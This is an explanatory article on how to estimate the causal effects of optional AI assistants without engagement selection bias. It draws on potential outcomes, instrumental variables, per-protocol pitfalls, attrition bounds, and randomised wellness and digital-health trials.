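# Measuring the Real-World Effects of AI Assistants Without Engagement Selection Bias

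## What does it mean to measure the effect of an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a deployed system, usually running on a language model, that people may use or ignore while they work, study or look after their health. Measuring its effect means finding out how much the assistant itself changes something that matters outside the conversation, such as an exam mark, a prescription or the time a programmer needs to fix a bug. Governments call this impact evaluation. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025), the UK government's companion to the Treasury's evaluation handbook, describes it as a systematic assessment of whether an intervention achieved its intended results, to what extent, how and why.

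Measuring an AI assistant's effect is difficult mainly because most assistants are optional, so people choose whether and how much to use them. Researchers call this use engagement and measure it in logins, messages, minutes or features used. People who engage a lot tend to differ from people who don't, often in ways that would affect their results anyway. Engagement selection bias is the part of the gap in results between users and non-users that would exist even if the assistant did nothing.

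### Potential outcomes and the selection term

A student preparing for an exam has two potential outcomes, the mark she would get if she revised with the assistant and the mark she would get if she revised without it. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea of potential outcomes in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it in the 1970s. The assistant's effect on her is the difference between the two marks. Nobody can observe this effect directly, because she can only revise once for the exam. Her mark from last term can't substitute for the missing one, because she has learned things since. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about the word "baseline". Some researchers use it for an earlier measurement of the same people and others for a control group without AI, but the earlier measurement cannot replace the control group.

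Researchers therefore compare groups of people, and the obvious groups are those who used the assistant and those who did not. A short piece of algebra shows what that comparison yields. Write Y₁ for a person's result with the assistant and Y₀ for the same person's result without it. Let D be 1 for users and 0 for non-users, and let E[ ] stand for an average. Then:

E[Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D = 1] + ( E[Y₀ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0] )

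The left-hand side is the observed average for users minus the observed average for non-users. On the right, E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D = 1] is the average effect on the people who used the assistant. The term in brackets is the selection term, the difference that would have existed between the two groups if nobody had used the assistant.

A hypothetical population shows how large the selection term can be. Half the people are motivated and would score 70 without the assistant, while the other half would score 60. In the motivated half, 80% of people use the assistant, compared with 20% of the other half. The assistant adds 1 point to each user's score.

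Every 100 people then include 50 users, of whom 40 are motivated and 10 are not. These users average 69 with the assistant and would have averaged 68 without it. The 50 non-users have the opposite mix, 10 motivated people and 40 others, and average 62. An analyst who compares users with non-users finds a gap of 7 points. The assistant accounts for 1 point of that gap and selection for the other 6. Collecting more data would narrow the margin of error, but the gap would still be 7 points.

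The selection term can also be negative. *The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter from the econometrics textbook by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, illustrates this with a 2005 US health survey in which people rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 respondents who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, and the 90,049 who had not averaged 2.07. If this difference were a causal effect, it would mean that hospitals make people ill. A more likely explanation is that ill people go to hospital, and a selection term of this kind may be large enough to hide a real benefit completely.

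AI assistants can produce the same pattern. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment with customer-service agents at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The researchers worried that agents whom customers already rated highly might use the assistant less. If so, comparing users with non-users would make the assistant look worse than it is. An analyst with only usage data can't tell whether the raw gap between the two groups overstates the assistant's benefit.

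### Four questions that impact claims run together

The claim that "the assistant improves results" could refer to the effect of offering the assistant, using it, using it more, or using one version instead of another. These are separate quantities, and a study that estimates one may provide no evidence about the others.

The effect of offering the assistant covers everyone who gets access, including those who never open it. A buyer such as a hospital or a school district needs this measure because it pays for the whole group. Take-up can stay low for a long time. Imas (2026), in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, reviews data on about 100,000 engineers at 500 firms, where only around half had started using AI coding tools 18 months after their employer bought them. In the invented population above, the assistant adds 1 point for a person who uses it, though a careless advertisement would claim 7.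 Giving everyone access raises the average score by only half a point, from 65 to 65.5, because half the people ignore the assistant.

Sometimes researchers can measure only the effect of access. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examines the launch of an AI writing tool on the petition site Change.org. The researchers knew when users in each country had access to the tool, but they could not reliably tell who had used it to write a petition, because software for detecting AI-written text makes mistakes. They therefore defined the intervention as access.

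The effect of using an assistant matters to someone deciding whether to use it. A patient deciding whether to consult a chatbot before an appointment learns little from an average effect that includes thousands of people who were sent a link to the chatbot and ignored it.

The effect of an assistant may also depend on how much someone uses it. A person who already relies on one for an hour a day may want to know what a second hour would do, as may a designer considering adding reminders and streaks. The second hour could be useless or harmful even if the first is useful. An experiment that compares some use with none cannot measure the effect of the second hour unless it also varies the amount of use.

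When designers show two variants of a product to randomly chosen users, they estimate the effect of one version against another. That estimate is easy to mistake for evidence about the product as a whole. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week chatbot experiment by Fang and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to different modes of interaction and types of conversation. They found that the assigned condition had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The experimenters had not randomised the amount of use, so this second finding is open to selection bias, since people who were already doing badly may have turned to the chatbot more. The null result between versions is compatible with every version helping, harming or doing nothing, as long as their effects were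 about equal.

Regulators may need any of the four, depending on the rule they are considering. They need to know the effect of access for an age limit, the effect of more use for a cap on daily minutes, and the difference between versions for a design standard.

Each of the questions also needs a comparator. "Without the assistant" could mean working unaided, with a search engine or an older tool, or with a rival assistant. People may do much better with an assistant than unaided, but no better than with the search engine they had before.

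### What randomising the offer achieves

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each person in the invented population and offers the assistant only to those who get heads. The coin toss does not depend on motivation, so in a large enough sample half of each group is motivated, and both groups would average 65 without the assistant. The selection term is the difference between these two averages, so it is zero. Randomisation also balances traits that nobody measured or thought of, which is its main advantage over adjusting for a list of known differences.

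With the bias gone, several quantities become available. Their names recur throughout the research on this subject:

- The **intention-to-treat effect** is the difference in average results between everyone randomly offered or encouraged to use the assistant and everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. It answers the buyer's question.
- The **take-up difference**, which economists call the first stage, is how much the offer raised the share of people who used the assistant.
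- **Compliers** are people who use the assistant if they get the offer and would not otherwise. Always-takers would use it either way, and never-takers would not use it in either case.
- The **local average treatment effect** is the average effect of use among compliers. Medical papers call it the complier average causal effect. Under certain conditions it equals the intention-to-treat effect divided by the take-up difference.
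- An **instrument** is something that changes whether people use the assistant, is unrelated to who they are, and affects the outcome only through use. A randomised offer is the most common example in this field.

Economists were looking for instruments long before AI assistants existed. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994), which introduced the term, uses the example of the American draft lottery of the Vietnam era. The lottery assigned random numbers to dates of birth, and men with low numbers were more likely to end up in the military. Comparing the later earnings of men with low and high numbers therefore gives evidence about how military service affected earnings, even though many men volunteered or avoided service for their own reasons. The paper also cautions that randomness makes an instrument unrelated to who people are but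 does not guarantee that it affects the outcome only through the treatment, in this case military service. Researchers have to argue for that condition case by case, and no test can confirm it.

A recent hospital experiment includes all of these quantities. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomised access to a medical chatbot among patients who had booked outpatient appointments online at a large public hospital in Sichuan. The offered group received a link to the chatbot and a message encouraging them to use it before their visit. The chatbot tended to warn about medicines and to recommend diagnostic tests freely.

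Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits in the offered group, or 17.1%. The control group had no access to it, so the difference in take-up was also about 17 percentage points. The offer lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 points, from roughly 87%. This is the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing 4.6 by 0.17 gives about 27 points, which is the researchers' estimate of the chatbot's effect when patients used it. A hospital manager planning to send the link to every patient should expect a drop of about 4.6 points, at least while take-up stays the same. The 27-point estimate is more relevant to a patient who intends to use the chatbot.

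However, the 27-point figure describes only the patients who took up the offer. They were younger than the rest and more likely to be male, to have a job and to be on a first visit. The experiment doesn't show what the chatbot would have done for the other 83%, and the figure applies to them only if they would have responded the same way.

Who complies also depends on how a study encourages people. *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from the political science network EGAP, points out that encouraging people by phone instead of with money can change who complies, and with it the effect that the study estimates. A stronger push reaches people who are more reluctant. In *Design-based nested instrumental variable analysis*, biostatisticians Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a cancer-screening trial at one American health system, where a 1997 change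 to the consent procedure raised take-up from 52% to 79% of those assigned to screening. They estimated that about 27% of participants would comply only under the later procedure. Two experiments with the same AI assistant could likewise correctly report different effects of use because one sent an email and the other paid for an afternoon of training.

### Why comparing only those who accepted brings the bias back

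83% of the offered group ignored the chatbot. Leaving them out and comparing only the people who accepted with the control group undoes the randomisation, because the offer was assigned at random but people chose whether to accept it. Those who accepted are again a self-selected group, while the control group still contains both people who would have accepted and people who would have declined.

The damage is easy to calculate in the invented population. Suppose 1,000 people are offered the assistant, and another 1,000 are not offered it and cannot get it elsewhere. As before, 500 of those offered it accept.

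| Comparison | Averages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered, against everyone not offered | 65.5 and 65 | 0.5 |
| The same difference, divided by the take-up difference of 50% | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 | 1 |
| Those who accepted, against everyone not offered | 69 and 65 | 4 |
| All users, against all non-users in both groups | 69 and 64 | 5 |
| Those who accepted, against those who declined | 69 and 62 | 7 |

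The true effect of use is 1 point. The last three rows all come from a properly randomised experiment, yet each is wrong by a factor of at least four. Someone could report any of these three figures and truthfully say that it came from a randomised trial, so it helps to check which people the comparison included.

Per-protocol analyses, which include only the participants who followed the treatment plan, are common in medical research. *Non-adherence in randomised controlled trials* (Mostazir, Buckman and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 56% of trials published between 1991 and 2015 reported one. The paper also reanalyses seven trials of depression treatments, with 3,467 participants in total, and calculates the intention-to-treat, per-protocol and complier estimates for each.

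The three estimates often differed. In one trial of cognitive behavioural therapy, assignment to therapy lowered scores on a standard depression questionnaire by 7.0 points, while the per-protocol estimate was a fall of 7.5 and the complier estimate a fall of 11.4. In a trial that promoted physical activity, assignment lowered scores by 0.5 points and the complier estimate was a fall of 1.2, but the per-protocol estimate was a rise of 0.1. None of the activity trial's three estimates can be distinguished from zero, so the change of sign may be chance. Still, it shows that dropping people who did not adhere does not shift the estimate in a predictable direction, because doing so removes the dilution that non-adherence causes but adds selection bias of unknown size and sign. On average, 73% of people in these trials' treatment groups adhered. When only 17% of people take up an offer, as in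 the Sichuan hospital, those who accept can be far less typical, so the potential for bias is greater.

Statisticians broadly agree that a naive per-protocol analysis is biased, but they disagree about how much prominence to give estimates other than the intention-to-treat effect. In early 2026 Troxel and colleagues argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that journals should report only the effect of assignment in the main text of trial reports and move other estimates to the supplement. Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026) objected in *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* that this can leave the clinically interesting question unanswered. They cite a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide in which 19.7% of the placebo group went on to take additional glucose-lowering medicines, compared with 4.0% of those on the highest dose. The effect of assignment in that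 trial therefore compares semaglutide with a placebo often supplemented by other drugs. Several of these critics work for drug companies, which have an interest in the effect of taking a medicine rather than being prescribed it, but their example is still valid. The same problem can arise in trials of AI assistants, because someone denied one assistant may open another.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the intention-to-treat effect and the complier effect separately, and choosing the quantity of interest before collecting any data. Researchers who choose later can switch between the effect of the offer, the effect of use and the effect in some subgroup until one looks impressive. The guidelines also offer a template for stating a result, which includes the population, what the researchers assigned, the size of the change,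 the comparator and the period. The Sichuan result can be stated this way: among patients who booked online at one hospital in June 2025, the offer of a chatbot before the visit lowered the chance of a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, compared with no offer.

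## Why do people who use an assistant differ from those who do not?

Engagement selection bias has several causes, and they don't all push an estimate in the same direction. Much of the clearest evidence about them comes from drug trials and online advertising, where researchers could check the naive comparison against a randomised control group.

### Motivation and prior health

People who use something as intended are often people who would have done well without it. The best-known demonstration is the Coronary Drug Project, a large trial that began in the 1960s and tested several cholesterol-lowering drugs in men who had survived a heart attack. *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, a commentary by Curt Furberg in the James Lind Library, presents its results for the drug clofibrate alongside those of a later aspirin trial. The table shows the share of patients who died during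 each trial. In the Coronary Drug Project, good adherence meant taking at least 80% of the pills.

| Group | Good adherers | Poor adherers | Everyone assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Placebo in the clofibrate trial | 15.1% | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| Aspirin | 6.1% | 21.9% | 10.9% |
| Placebo in the aspirin trial | 5.1% | 22.0% | 9.7% |

Neither clofibrate nor the placebo lowered mortality by an amount the researchers could distinguish from chance, so nearly all of the gap between good and poor adherers reflects who they were or what happened to them. An analyst who saw only the first row might have credited clofibrate with preventing almost 10 deaths per 100 men, but the same reasoning would credit the placebo with preventing 13.

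The researchers adjusted for 40 characteristics that they had recorded at the start and that predicted death, but this barely changed the gap. Simpson, Eurich and colleagues (2006) combined studies of many drugs in *A meta-analysis of the association between adherence to drug therapy and mortality*. Good adherers had lower odds of dying than poor adherers, by 44% among people taking a placebo and 45% among people taking a real drug. Simpson and colleagues suggested that taking pills reliably may be a sign of other healthy behaviour, such as eating well and keeping appointments.

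The pattern has exceptions. In the same meta-analysis, good adherence to harmful drugs was associated with higher mortality, and the James Lind Library mentions two heart trials in which adherence had no clear relationship with outcomes. Still, people who adhere to a treatment usually have better outcomes. A student who opens a tutoring assistant every evening probably also does her homework, so a comparison with students who never open it will include the effect of the homework in the estimate of the assistant's effect.

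### Starting at a bad moment

People often seek help when their problems are worse than usual. Since most problems fluctuate, the next measurement tends to be better whether or not the help worked. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose people have an anxiety score of 10 in three weeks out of four and 16 in the fourth, with the bad weeks falling at random. Their long-run average is 11.5. If they install a mental health chatbot only during bad weeks, everyone starts at 16. Even if the chatbot has no effect, the group will average 11.5 a month later, which will look like an improvement of 4.5 points.

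Many people start using an assistant during a bad week. Any study that follows them from the day they start will overstate the assistant's benefit, because many would have improved anyway. In a survey taken on a single day, new users will look worse than non-users because many of them are still in that bad week.

Without a control group, it is hard to separate a real effect from regression to the mean. In *Implementation and real-world feasibility of a digital psoriasis self-management app*, a study with no control group, Glatzel, Steffens and colleagues (2026) gave 182 patients at two German university hospitals an app for recording their symptoms. Psoriasis is a skin disease that comes and goes, and patients could join only if they had more than three visible patches, so the study tended to enrol people when their skin was worse than usual. Among patients measured at both the start and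 the end of the year, median severity fell from 3.0 to 1.0 on a scale that runs to 72.

Regression to the mean would produce some of that fall, but nobody can say how much. Many patients also changed their medication during the year. Among those whose treatment stayed the same, severity fell by about 0.75 points, though these patients may have had less room to improve. The researchers concluded that they could not attribute the changes to the app.

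### Staying because things are going well

A good outcome can lead people to keep using an assistant, although analysts who find that regular users do better usually assume that use came first. Suppose 100 people try a useless fitness assistant, and 50 of them get fitter for other reasons. Getting fitter is encouraging, so 35 of those 50 keep using it, compared with 15 of the other 50. As a result, 70% of those who kept using it got fitter, compared with 30% of those who stopped.

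Something similar probably happened in the Coronary Drug Project. The James Lind Library notes that patients may develop complications that both shorten their lives and stop them taking their pills. Data collected at the start of a trial can't reflect an illness that begins two years later, which may be one reason the original adjustment achieved so little. Decades later, when statisticians also adjusted for changes in the men's health from visit to visit, most of the gap in the placebo group disappeared.

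Reverse causation can also make users look worse. People who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely may stop when they make friends, while those who are still lonely keep using it. The direction of the bias depends on whether improvement makes people more likely to continue or to stop, and researchers can't tell which from usage logs alone.

### Busy days

People do more of everything online on some days than on others. Lewis, Rao and Reiley, economists who ran advertising experiments at Yahoo, called the resulting error "activity bias". As they explain in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, people only see online advertisements while browsing, so active browsers see more of them. Active browsers also search, buy and sign up for more things, so seeing an advertisement is correlated with all these activities even if it causes none of them.

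In one experiment, a national brand advertised on Yahoo's home page for a single day, while a randomly chosen control group saw an irrelevant advertisement instead. People who saw the brand's advertisement searched for terms related to the brand about twice as often as usual that day, but the control group's searches for the brand rose almost as much. The difference between the two groups was 5.1%. Without the control group, the doubling would normally have counted as a success for the advertisement.

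Another experiment recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some watched a video promoting Yahoo's websites and others watched an unrelated political advertisement. Both groups visited Yahoo far more often on the day they watched their video than before. The estimated effect of the Yahoo video was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The bias in these experiments came from differences between one person's days, so comparing each person with herself on other days would not have removed it. Similarly, a company may find that even employees who regularly use an AI assistant finish more tasks on the days they open it, but this may be because they have more work to do on those days.

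Activity bias matters most when the true effect is small compared with ordinary variation. Lewis and colleagues describe a typical retail campaign in which customers spend an average of $7 over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75. A profitable campaign might raise that average by 35 cents. Seeing the advertisement would then explain about 0.0005% of the variation in spending, and a hidden difference between viewers and non-viewers that explained 0.01% would account for 20 times as much. In research on how schooling affects wages, by contrast, they put the bias at roughly one eighth the size of the effect. An assistant with a modest effect on a noisy outcome, such as a worker's monthly sales, is more like the advertising case.

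### When selection hides a benefit

Activity doesn't always make a product look better. In 2007, Yahoo ran an advertising experiment with about 1.6 million existing customers of a North American retailer. The researchers randomly assigned 81% of them to a group that could see the retailer's advertisements and the rest to a control group that could not. Sales rose by nearly 5% relative to the control group. The first estimate was too noisy to exclude zero, but a more precise analysis of the same experiment later did.

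The researchers then analyzed the data as if they had no control group. Within the group that could see the advertisements, they compared customers who had seen them with those who had not. This comparison gave a negative effect three times as large as the positive effect estimated by the experiment. It would have led the retailer to believe, with high statistical confidence, that advertising drove customers away. However, heavy users of Yahoo bought less from this retailer regardless of advertising, and had done so before the campaign. If the true effect is +1, the selection term is −4 and the raw gap is −3.

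Selection can run in this direction with language models too. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (2026), Shin, Kim and Shin studied 1,134,512 complaints about financial companies that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, between 2015 and 2024. They used detection software to identify complaints probably written with a language model. The share of such complaints rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 9.8% in March 2024. Early use was highest in areas where more residents spoke a language other than English at home.

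People who used a language model to write complaints about financial products won some form of relief, such as a refund, in 49.3% of cases, compared with 39.9% for other people. After accounting for the type of complaint, the product, the content of the text and the characteristics of the area, the researchers found that people more inclined to use a language model were less likely to win relief without one. The raw gap does not show this disadvantage. The finding is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the instrumental variable used to estimate it.

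Because of this negative selection, a comparison with extensive controls may understate the benefit. Yet the raw gap of 9.4 points is larger than the researchers' own estimate of the effect, 6.9 points. If their estimate is right, the raw comparison overstated the benefit of language models, and adjusting for everything in the database could have produced a figure that was too low. Removing one source of bias can leave another that pushes the opposite way, so an adjusted estimate isn't necessarily closer to the truth than a raw one.

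### Attrition is selection over time

Selection continues after people start using a product. Attrition, the loss of people or their outcome data during a study, can be very fast. Pratap, Chaibub Neto and colleagues (2020), in *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies*, pooled usage records from 109,914 participants in eight American studies run through smartphone apps. Participants stayed for a median of 5.5 days.

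The people who remained differed from the group that joined. Participants aged 60 or over stayed for a median of 7 days, while those under 50 stayed for 2 or 3. People who had the disease under study stayed for 13 days, compared with 6 for people without it. In two of the studies, participants referred by their doctor stayed for 44 days, compared with 4 for people with the disease who had signed up on their own. After a month, the remaining participants in a study like this are mostly older, sicker and under closer medical care than the original group, so the average health of active users could get worse even if nobody's health changed.

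The psoriasis study lost the opposite kind of patient, those who were much sicker at the start. Of the 182 people who enrolled, 41.8% missed the final visit. Their median severity at the start was 10.0, compared with 3.0 for those who completed the year. Mean severity fell from 8.6 among everyone measured at the start to 1.9 among those measured at the end, an apparent improvement of 6.7 points. But the patients who completed all the visits had started at a mean of only 6.2, so roughly 2.4 points of the fall, more than a third, came from sicker patients dropping out.

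Glatzel and colleagues avoided this error in their main comparison by using only patients with both measurements. This keeps the group being averaged the same, but the result covers only the patients who stayed. Nobody knows how the others fared. They may have found the app useless, recovered, or moved to another doctor.

Trials can retain participants for longer, but those participants may not behave like ordinary users. In *Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement*, Baumel, Edan and Kane (2019) compared published usage figures for unguided mental health programs (those without a therapist or coach) with data on the public's use of the same programs. In 11 comparisons where researchers had recruited participants and assessed them before and after, the median usage was 4.06 times the real-world figure.

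Payment and reminders can't explain the difference, because the comparison excluded studies that paid people to use a program or had staff remind them to do so, according to a summary from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. Differences in how the two sources measured usage don't seem to explain it either. In three further comparisons, which involved ordinary users who had not gone through any trial procedures, the published figures were 0.84, 1.05 and 1.27 times the real-world ones. These ratios are all close to 1, though three is a small number of comparisons.

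There are two likely explanations. Sanatkar, Baldwin and colleagues (2021), in *e-Mental Health Program Usage Patterns in Randomized Controlled Trials*, point out that people who volunteer for a trial may be more motivated than others to follow its instructions. Contact with researchers and regular questionnaires may also prompt people to use a program they would otherwise have forgotten. Baumel and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. In either case, a trial may correctly measure the effect of offering a program to its participants but poorly predict what happens after a public release. *Using Cluster Analysis to Explore Engagement and e-Attainment as Emergent Behavior* cites a review of eleven mental health programs in everyday use outside trials, in which only 0.5% to 28.6% of users completed the whole program.

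### How much can missing outcomes change a randomised result?

Attrition can also bias a randomised trial. Suppose researchers randomly offer a tutoring assistant to 1,000 students and leave another 1,000 without it, then ask all of them for their exam marks. In the offered group 60% reply, compared with 50% in the control group. The two groups were comparable at the start, but the 600 students who replied in the first may differ from the 500 who replied in the second. Perhaps the assistant encouraged some weak students to stay in touch, or students who liked it were more willing to help its makers.

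Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to calculate how much selective reporting could bias the estimate. His method assumes that the offer changes willingness to report in one direction only, so it may persuade some students to report but never puts off a student who would have reported without it.

Because the groups were random, the offered group should contain about 500 students who would have reported either way, just as the control group does. The other 100 replies come from students who reported only because of the offer. Their share of the replies in the offered group is:

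(0.60 − 0.50) / 0.60 = 1/6

Nobody knows which sixth of the offered group they are. At the extremes, they could have the highest marks or the lowest, so the method removes the top sixth of the group's marks, then restores it and removes the bottom sixth.

Say the 600 marks, sorted from lowest to highest, fall into six blocks of 100 with averages of 50, 56, 62, 68, 74 and 80. The control group's 500 marks average 63.

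| Marks kept from the offered group | Average | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 65 | +2 |
| The lowest 500, without the top sixth | 62 | −1 |
| The highest 500, without the bottom sixth | 68 | +5 |

If the analyst ignores the missing marks, the estimated effect is a gain of 2 points. Allowing for them, the effect could be anywhere from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. Economists call these limits Lee bounds. They apply only to students who would have reported their marks with or without the offer, and they don't include the usual statistical uncertainty. If the control group had replied more often, the analyst would trim that group's marks instead.

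The width of the bounds depends much more on the difference between the two groups' reporting rates than on how many outcomes are missing. Lee applied the method to a randomised evaluation of the Job Corps, an American residential training programme for disadvantaged young people, to find out whether it raised hourly wages. Wages exist only for people who have jobs, and the programme affected who had one. Ninety weeks after random assignment, wages were missing for about 54% of the sample, but the bounds were still narrow, a gain of between 4.2% and 4.3%, because the two groups had almost the same employment rate at that point.

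After four years the gap in employment rates had grown, and the data could rule out only effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%. That range was still far narrower than the −75% to +80% from the older worst-case method, which assumes nothing about the missing wages.

The narrower range depends on the one-direction assumption, which *Trimming for Bounds on Treatment Effects with Missing Outcomes*, an earlier version of Lee's paper, identifies as the key one. Offering an AI assistant could easily violate it. If the offer makes 100 satisfied students reply who would otherwise have stayed silent, and annoys 100 others so much that they stop replying, the reporting rates will be equal, so the method will trim nothing and return a single misleading number. Researchers can avoid the assumption by collecting everyone's outcomes, for example from school exam records, which include the students who stopped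 using the assistant in the first week.

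## What happened in digital health when participation was randomised?

Employers and health insurers were buying optional health programmes long before AI assistants existed. Most of the evidence for those programmes came from comparing participants with non-participants. A post on The Health Care Blog (2014), which defends such comparisons, cites a 1998 study of Procter & Gamble's health promotion programme. In the third year, lifestyle-related medical costs differed by 36% between 3,993 participants and 4,341 non-participants. Two large randomised trials published in 2019 found no savings from similar programmes. One of them also reported the result that comparing participants with non-participants would have given.

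### The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study

*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) reports a trial at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. The researchers analysed it twice, once as a randomised experiment and once as if they had no control group. The programme, iThrive, ran partly through a website. It was not an app, but like an app it was optional, and people had to keep taking part to get much out of it.

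The researchers invited 12,459 university employees to join the study, and 4,834 completed the survey required for entry. They randomly selected 3,300 of these people to be offered iThrive and excluded the other 1,534 from it. The first step was a health screening and an online questionnaire about habits. Employees who completed both could then choose activities such as weight management classes, tai chi or a helpline for quitting smoking. They got paid time off to take part and a randomly assigned reward of $50 to $350 for completing everything in the first year. Of those offered iThrive, 56% completed the first step, but only 27% finished an activity in the autumn and 22% in the spring.

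Many of the outcomes came from insurance claims, personnel files, card swipes at the campus gyms and the published results of a local running event. The claims data included only the 67% of employees on the university's most popular insurance plan.

Participants differed from non-participants before iThrive began. In the previous 13 months, people in the offered group who later completed the first step had spent $115 a month less on medical care than those who did not. The average for the whole group was $479 a month. Participants were also 8.9 percentage points more likely to have run in the local races, which 11.8% of the group had done, and they had visited the gym more often.

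Participants were healthier than non-participants by some measures but not by others. They were less likely to have had very high medical bills, but also less likely to have had none. They had taken slightly more sick leave and were less likely to work more than 50 hours a week. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore have been biased in iThrive's favour on medical bills and against it on sick days.

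After a year, Jones and colleagues compared participants with non-participants within the offered group, as an evaluator without a control group would. They then estimated the effect of completing the first step, using the random offer as an instrument. For both analyses, an algorithm chose control variables from a long list that included age, pay, earlier outcomes, smoking, chronic illness and combinations of these.

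| Outcome in the first year | Participants minus non-participants | The same, with controls | Randomised estimate, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$137 | −$104 | +$52 |
| Ran in the local races | +5.9 points | +2.4 points | −1.1 points |
| Gym visits per year | +3.5 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| Left the university's employment | −8.0 points | −6.3 points | −2.3 points |
| Had ever had a health screening | +7.3 points | +6.1 points | +5.6 points |
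| Believed management prioritised health and safety | −0.4 points | −0.7 points | +7.7 points |

The first four randomised estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the control group, the researchers could have adjusted extensively and still reported that iThrive cut medical spending by $104 a month. The adjustment removed only about a quarter of the raw gap in spending and three-fifths of the gap in running.

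The spending result is weaker evidence of bias than the running result because both of its estimates are less precise. The 99% confidence interval for the randomised estimate of spending runs from about −$101 to +$205, so it only just excludes a saving of $104, and that $104 has a margin of error of roughly $121 either way. The running result arose because people who already ran were more interested in a wellness programme and kept running.

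The link between participating and staying in the job is probably reverse causation. Aaron Carroll reports in The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, that 15.4% of non-participants left their jobs during the year, compared with 7.2% of participants. In the randomised comparison, 12% of the control group left, compared with 10.8% of the group offered the programme. An employee who expects to leave in October has little reason to book a screening in September, and personnel files don't record that she has been applying elsewhere.

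The last two rows of the table, on health screening and management, differ from the others. The two methods roughly agree about health screening, as expected, since the first step of the programme included a screening. For management, the comparison of participants with non-participants missed an effect that the experiment detected. The offer of the programme raised the share of employees who believed that management prioritised health and safety by 5.7 percentage points. Most likely, employees noticed that their employer was offering the programme, whether or not they took part. If so, the offer changed non-participants' minds too, and comparing them with participants would miss the effect. The 7.7 in the table would also overstate the effect of participation, because the offer itself would have influenced employees' opinions. The offer's effect had faded by the second year.

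The offer still produced no detectable savings after 30 months. With extreme bills capped, it raised spending by an estimated $6 a month (95% confidence interval −$34 to +$45).

The trial provides less evidence about the 7,625 employees who never joined the study, because random assignment removed selection between the study's two groups but not selection into the study. Before iThrive began, these employees' medical spending averaged $579 a month, compared with $506 in the control group and $465 in the group offered the program, and fewer of them had run in the races.

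### A trial that randomised whole workplaces

When researchers randomise individuals in one workplace, participants may pass advice and habits to colleagues in the control group, which would hide a real effect. This spillover was probably small in Illinois, where 3% of the control group said they had talked about iThrive with a co-worker, compared with 44% of the offered group. Song and Baicker (2019), in *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes*, reduced the risk further by randomising whole sites of BJ's Wholesale Club, an American warehouse retailer.

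Registered dietitians ran eight modules on nutrition, exercise, stress and related topics at 20 randomly chosen sites with 4,037 employees. Another 140 sites, with 28,937 employees, had no programme. After 18 months, 69.8% of surveyed employees at the programme sites reported exercising regularly, compared with 61.9% at the control sites, and 69.2% said they were actively managing their weight, compared with 54.7%. Song and Baicker found no significant effect on the other 27 survey outcomes, or on any of 10 clinical measures, 38 measures of health spending and use, and 3 employment outcomes.

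More employees said they were managing their weight, but there was no detectable change in body mass index, one of the clinical measures. The new habits may have needed longer to work, or people whose workplace had just hosted nutrition classes may have been more likely to give the answer they thought was expected. The third year of data makes the first explanation less likely. SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, reported in 2021 that more employees at the programme sites still said they were managing their weight, but there were still no significant differences in clinical measures, spending, absence or job performance.

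The results of Song and Baicker's trial were a surprise given their 2010 meta-analysis with David Cutler, which, according to Harvard Medical School, found a return of roughly three dollars for every dollar spent on wellness programmes. In Illinois, Jones and colleagues ruled out the savings reported in that meta-analysis with 99% confidence.

### Apps for diabetes and other conditions

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American organisation, reviews the evidence on digital health products for the insurers, employers and hospitals that buy them. PHTI's *Digital Diabetes Management Solutions* (2024) covers eight products for adults with type 2 diabetes. The reviewers screened more than 1,100 pieces of evidence, looked at another 120 references from companies, and analysed 69 articles. Their main outcome was HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects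 average blood sugar over about three months. The threshold for diabetes is 6.5%.

Seven of the eight products combined home glucose readings with monitoring by a doctor or with reminders, education and coaching. As a group, these products lowered HbA1c by 0.23 to 0.60 percentage points more than usual care did. PHTI considers a difference of at least 0.5 points clinically meaningful, such as a fall from 8.0% to 7.5%. Only 3 of the 10 comparative studies in the review found a difference that large. Comparative studies are not always randomised, so selection may have inflated these modest gains.

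PHTI also estimated that the products cost more than they save. If a quarter of eligible people used them, remote monitoring would add $21.3 million to first-year health spending for every million people with commercial insurance, and the coaching products would add $5.1 million. Companies in the industry called the analysis flawed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Diabetes management tools not worth the cost, study finds*.

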